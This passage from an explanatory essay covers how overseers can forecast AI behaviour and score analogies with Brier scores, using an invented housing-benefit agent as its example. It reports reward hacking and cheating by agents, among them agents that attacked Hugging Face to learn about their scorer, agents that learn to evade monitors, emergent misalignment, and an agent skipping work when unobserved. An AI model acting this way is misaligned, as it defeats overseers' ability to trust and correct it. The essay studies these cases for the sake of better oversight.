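Suppose success earns 10 points, a detected violation loses 20, and breaking the rule raises the chance of success from 40 to 90 percent. Breaking the rule then earns an extra 0.5 × 10 = 5 points on average, which is more than the expected penalty whenever the chance of detection is below 25 percent. More training can make the problem worse, because an agent that gets better at avoiding the monitor is caught less often. An agent might also learn to respect rules only in situations that look like alignment training. Baum's argument is about incentives, so it shows what behaviour training can favour but not how often models learn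 that behaviour.

A model could still come to want the reward. If thinking about how a program will mark its work leads to higher marks, training will strengthen that kind of thinking, and the model may carry it into new tasks. The two possibilities lead to different predictions:

| Situation | If the model pursues the reward | If past rewards only shaped its habits |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar shortcut now loses points, and the model has been told so | It stops using the shortcut | It may go on using it |
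| The model learns of an unfamiliar way to gain points | It tries it | It may ignore it |
| The model is convinced that nobody will score the task | It has no reason to cheat | It may cheat anyway |

The evidence so far is mixed. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn about their scorer acted much as a system that pursues credit would. In Vaid's experiments, nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, as such a system would. But most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, although the label suggested it would earn them nothing. After an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. Imitation or habit explains those results better than a desire for approval does.

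The difference affects what an overseer should do. If a model pursues the reward, making the grader more accurate should improve its behaviour, at least until it finds a new way to fool the grader. If a model only has habits that were rewarded in training, a better grader after release will change nothing, because the grader no longer updates the weights. The developer would have to find the habit and train the model again.

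## How can an overseer test an analogy before relying on it?

People find it much easier to explain what a model did than to predict what it will do. Emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training examples, now looks almost inevitable if we think of a model as playing a character. Before publishing the discovery, the researchers asked people to predict the result without revealing it. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, says in a 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, that the people in this "little survey" did not expect it and that he knew of no earlier theory that had predicted it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post by researchers who followed up the work, describes the respondents as experts and the result as "highly unexpected".

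The character analogy had been around since 2022, so people could have used it to predict the result. Once they knew the result, they could explain it in a few sentences. Evans gives the same explanation but adds that researchers still don't fully understand the effect. For example, they don't fully understand why training on insecure code misaligns stronger models more reliably than weaker ones.

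### How well do people predict a model's behaviour?

A few studies have scored people's predictions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions of the questions. A question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might become one about a sports car. When the volunteers could read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

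The explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the new question, but they could mislead when they included a persuasive but irrelevant detail. An analogy could mislead an overseer in the same way, by offering a satisfying story that raises their confidence much more than their accuracy.

Overseers also rely on the reasoning that many models write out. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, 2025) tested whether people can follow it. They took models' written solutions to simple maths problems, removed one sentence at a time, and checked whether a later sentence changed. They then showed 80 people with university degrees four of the earlier sentences, only one of which had affected the later sentence, and asked which it was. Participants chose correctly 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and those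 with experience of AI did no better.

In one problem, about a runner called James, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" was affected by removing the earlier remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", but not by removing an earlier sentence that gave the same distance. We might expect the sentence to depend on the one that gave the distance, and in a person's reasoning the remark would be filler.

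Expertise doesn't guarantee good forecasts. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), 25 experts predicted which AI research ideas would succeed. They were right 48.9 percent of the time, compared with 64.4 percent for an AI system trained for the task. The experts were forecasting whether methods would work, which is a little different from forecasting how a model will behave.

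AI systems struggle to forecast behaviour too. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems whether training a particular model on a particular set of examples would make it more deceptive, more flattering or worse in some other way. On a set of questions where half the answers were yes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 percent of the time and Claude Fable 5 51 percent. Models did worse than chance when they forecast how training would change them, so asking a model about the effects of its training can't replace testing it.

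A more methodical forecaster was right 69.7 percent of the time. It used an AI system to read the training examples and rate how strongly and how broadly they encouraged misbehaviour. A simple formula then combined those ratings with how often the same misbehaviour had appeared after training other models and how often the model in question already showed it. The multiple-choice questions used to measure misbehaviour may not match what a model does in conversation. Before considering what an analogy suggests, an overseer can copy part of this method by finding out how often similar systems have misbehaved.

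### A procedure for testing an analogy

Suppose a city is deciding whether to let an AI agent check applications for housing benefit. The agent must open every document attached to an application before it makes a recommendation. An official compares the agent to an employee on probation and worries that it will skip documents when nobody is checking. (This example is invented, including all its numbers.) The official could test the comparison in seven steps:

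1. State a question that a test can answer. "Is the agent conscientious?" is too vague. "Does the agent skip more documents when its instructions say that nobody will review the file?" is a question the official can answer by counting.
2. Write down the relation that the analogy carries over. Employees may cut corners when nobody is watching because careful work takes effort and they risk their jobs only if someone notices. The agent's polite emails are also like an employee's, but they have nothing to do with this relation.
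3. Check whether the cause exists in the AI system. The official needs evidence that the agent behaves differently when the text mentions a review, and that something makes skipping documents worthwhile. Training that rewarded fast work might do that, so the official should ask the developer how training scored speed.
4. List the known disanalogies and what each one changes. The agent's weights stay fixed, for example, so it will not become bored after months of similar files.
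5. Work out what a rival analogy predicts, and look for a test on which the two disagree.
6. Record a probability for each result before running the test.
7. Run the test on realistic files, changing one thing at a time, and score the forecasts.

The second and third steps apply Bartha's conditions for a plausible analogy. An official who finds no sign of the cause at these steps has little reason to rely on the analogy, and so may not need to test it.

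Research on emergent misalignment shows why the rival explanation in the fifth step is useful. The usual explanation is that harmful training examples imply a malicious character. A rival explanation is that unusual training can disturb a model's good behaviour even if the examples are harmless. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, describes an experiment that fine-tuned models on examples of aesthetic preferences and, separately, of scatological ones. In the first group, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9 percent) were misaligned, as were 47 of 1,039 (4.5 percent) in the second. An earlier study found a rate of 4 percent after training on deliberately harmful code.

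These results support the rival explanation but don't rule out the first. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-4o did not become misaligned in the original experiment when researchers trained it on similar code without the security holes. A taste for scatological material might also suggest a less agreeable character. Still, anyone who had written down both predictions at the start would have known to try harmless but unusual examples.

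### Scoring three analogies

The official in the invented example compares the agent to an employee, autocomplete and an evolved animal, and chooses four tests. Each test compares 200 ordinary files with 200 altered ones. The result is a "yes" only if the share of files with skipped documents changes by at least 10 percentage points in the stated direction.

The official then writes down how likely each result would be if each analogy were right. The official would expect trouble when nobody is checking if the employee analogy is right, and trouble with unfamiliar material if the evolved animal analogy is right. The autocomplete analogy gives less definite forecasts here, because the official isn't sure what text usually follows such instructions.

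| Result | Employee | Autocomplete | Evolved animal | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips more when told that nobody will review the file | 95% | 60% | 10% | No |
| Skips more when the documents are handwritten, unlike those in training | 70% | 60% | 90% | Yes |
| Skips more when a file has 40 documents instead of 4 | 90% | 40% | 70% | Yes |
| Skips less when the instructions explain why the rule matters | 80% | 70% | 30% | Yes |
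| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.15 | |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Here p is the forecast probability, o is 1 if the result happened and 0 if it did not, and n is the number of forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. For the employee comparison, the calculation is:

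[(0.95 − 0)² + (0.70 − 1)² + (0.90 − 1)² + (0.80 − 1)²] / 4 = (0.9025 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.26

The employee comparison favored the correct outcome on three of the four tests but came last, scoring slightly worse than a forecast of 50 percent every time. Nearly all of its score comes from its 95 percent forecast on the first test, which was wrong and drew a penalty of 0.9025. Autocomplete favored the wrong outcome on two tests, but with less confidence, so its penalties were only 0.36 each, or 0.72 together. If the official had put the employee forecast for the first test at 60 percent, the employee comparison would have scored 0.125 and come first.

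This penalty is appropriate because people act on confident forecasts. An official who was 95 percent sure of the employee comparison might spend the whole budget on unannounced checks and never look at handwritten applications, where the agent skips documents. An official who was only 60 percent sure would have more reason to look for other problems.

Four tests are too few to settle which analogy is best. If the first result had gone the other way, the employee analogy would have scored 0.04 and the evolved animal analogy 0.35. The probabilities also depend on the official's understanding of employees and animals, so it would be fairer to have someone who favours each analogy supply its forecasts. The ranking applies only to skipped documents, so the official would need other tests to find out whether the agent makes up facts.

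Whether a Brier score is good also depends on how predictable the results are. In the main test in *Alignment Forecasting*, only about 22 percent of the questions had the answer yes, so someone who said 22 percent every time would have scored about 0.17. The best forecaster scored 0.134, which is a much smaller improvement on 0.17 than on 0.25, the score for always saying 50 percent. An official should compare an analogy with a simple forecast that always gives the average rate, and stop using the analogy if it does no better.

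### Explaining AI advice by analogy

Some researchers have tried to give people better analogies for AI advice instead of testing the ones they already have. He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) did this for medical images in *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*. An AI system might say that a certain pattern of glands in a biopsy indicates prostate cancer, which means little to most people. In the researchers' example, an easier explanation adds that this is like recognising a unicorn by its horn.

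They then asked 280 online workers to detect skin cancer with help from an imperfect AI system, wanting them to follow its advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. The analogies did not help them do this, and may have made them worse at it when they had to ask for the analogies. A plain explanation without an analogy worked somewhat better. It made participants less likely to reject good advice, though it also led some to accept bad advice.

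The comparison with a unicorn conveys that a symptom is a strong sign of a disease, but it doesn't help anyone notice when the AI system has misread the image. People would need to know what kinds of image the system gets wrong to notice that.

In an earlier study, *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) had 281 people decide on loan applications with advice from a system that was right 75 percent of the time. Explaining that figure by analogy did not help people decide when to follow the advice. It did not help in a second experiment either, where each of 248 participants saw analogies from several subjects. Where the analogies succeeded, people trusted the system a little more but used it no better. The researchers suspect that participants overestimated their own skill at judging loans, which no explanation of the system's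 accuracy would correct.

The same paper describes an experiment by Barilli and colleagues on medical risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 900. Adding an analogy lowered people's ratings of both risks by about one point on a seven-point scale, but did not help people tell the two apart, although one risk is nine times the other. Galesic and colleagues got better results in a study that used more familiar comparisons, such as "as a car alarm is to theft". These analogies helped people who were good with numbers solve hard medical problems, and helped people who were not good with numbers solve easy ones.

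The results of He's two studies show that an explanation can seem helpful without improving decisions, which is a good reason to score people's decisions instead of asking them whether an analogy helped. But people in both studies judged one piece of advice at a time, while an overseer has to predict how a system will behave across many cases, so the results don't rule out that analogies help with oversight.

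### Should overseers avoid human-like words?

The linguist Emily Bender and the researcher Nanna Inie would like people to stop using many of these comparisons altogether. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend words that describe what people build and use software to do:

| Usual wording | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Probabilistic automation |
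| Chatbot | Conversation simulator |
| Hallucination | Undesirable output |
| Goal | Success condition |
| AI agent | Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |
| ChatGPT assisted students | The students used ChatGPT |

They accept that some of the replacements are clumsy, but think a longer phrase can make people stop and consider what a system does. The last replacement in the table is clearly more useful to anyone investigating an incident, because it names the people who used the system, while "The agent deleted the files" leaves out who gave it permission to delete them.

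Some of the other replacements lose information that overseers need. "Undesirable output" covers both an insult and an invented court case, which an evaluator would test for differently. Replacing "goal" with "success condition" is a more serious problem, because a success condition is what the developers reward, and an overseer often wants to know whether the system has come to pursue something else.

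The main argument for keeping some human-like words is that they help people predict behaviour, as in Goedecke's Stockfish example. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) also discuss this argument in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, but warn that people who think of a model as a speaker or a companion easily bring in other social expectations. They recommend describing specific abilities, and suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue the goals people give it without having human-like motives or moral responsibility.

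There is less evidence that word choice affects people's judgments. Hou and colleagues found little effect in their experiment, and they cite a 2024 experiment by Inie and colleagues that also found little. So the case for new vocabulary depends more on clarity than on any measured change in trust.

Overseers can test individual words as they would test an analogy. The phrase "the agent wants credit for its answers" is useful for forecasting if it leads overseers to a correct prediction they would not have made from "the software outputs text". The official report can still leave out "wants" and state who built the agent, who ran it and what it did.

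### Changing the interface instead of teaching people

Macrine suggests that people respond to how a system talks regardless of what they know about it. If so, changing the interface should help more than teaching people about the system. She predicts that a synthetic voice, a face, and phrases such as "I think" and "I understand" have strong effects, and that apologies and jokes have mild ones.

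Macrine proposes an experiment in which two groups use the same model, one through text only and the other through a voice that speaks in the first person. Everyone first learns, and confirms, that the system has no inner life. If she is right, both groups will say afterwards that it has no mind, but people who heard the voice will treat it more like a person, for example by telling it more about themselves. If people's behaviour matches their stated beliefs instead, that will be evidence against her account.

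Nobody has reported results from this experiment, but part of the idea has some support. Macrine cites a study of 2,165 people in which adding a voice made a language model seem more human-like and its information seem more accurate. First-person pronouns affected trust only in some contexts. The study shows an interface can influence people, but it did not compare a new interface with teaching. Teaching may also do more than Macrine expects, because in the experiment by Chen, Kim and colleagues, the machine video made people react more strongly to contradictions.

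Changing an interface to avoid one analogy can introduce another. Macrine suggests replacing "I understand" with "The pattern matches", which encourages people to think of the model as a pattern-matcher. An overseer who took that literally might underestimate what the model can do. Removing first-person language could also hide evidence from people who monitor agents. If an agent writes "I think this target is simulated", a monitor needs to see those words because they may explain what the agent does next.

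### Who took part in these studies

Most of the participants were not people who oversee AI for a living:

| What researchers tested | Participants |
|---|---|
| Whether different analogies lead to different conclusions about electric circuits | High school and college students |
| Whether videos comparing language models to machines, tools or companions change beliefs | US adults without special knowledge of AI |
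| Whether analogies help people use an AI system's advice on skin cancer | Online workers without medical expertise |
| Whether people can tell which steps in a model's reasoning matter | Paid online participants with university degrees |
| Whether a model's explanations help people predict its answers | 28 volunteers |
| Whether people can predict which AI research ideas will work | 25 AI research experts |

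Of the people studied, the AI researchers and the experts who failed to predict emergent misalignment are the most like professional overseers. Their results suggest that technical knowledge does not make forecasts reliable, but neither group was deciding whether to approve an AI system or testing an analogy. Remedies from research on learning, such as using several analogies or refuting a specific mistake, also come mainly from work with students and other learners.

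The seven steps combine methods that each have some support on their own, and an agency could test the combination on its own evaluators. Every evaluator would record probabilities before each test, but a randomly chosen half would first work out what a rival analogy predicts. After a few dozen tests, the agency could compare the two groups' Brier scores to see whether the extra step improved forecasts.
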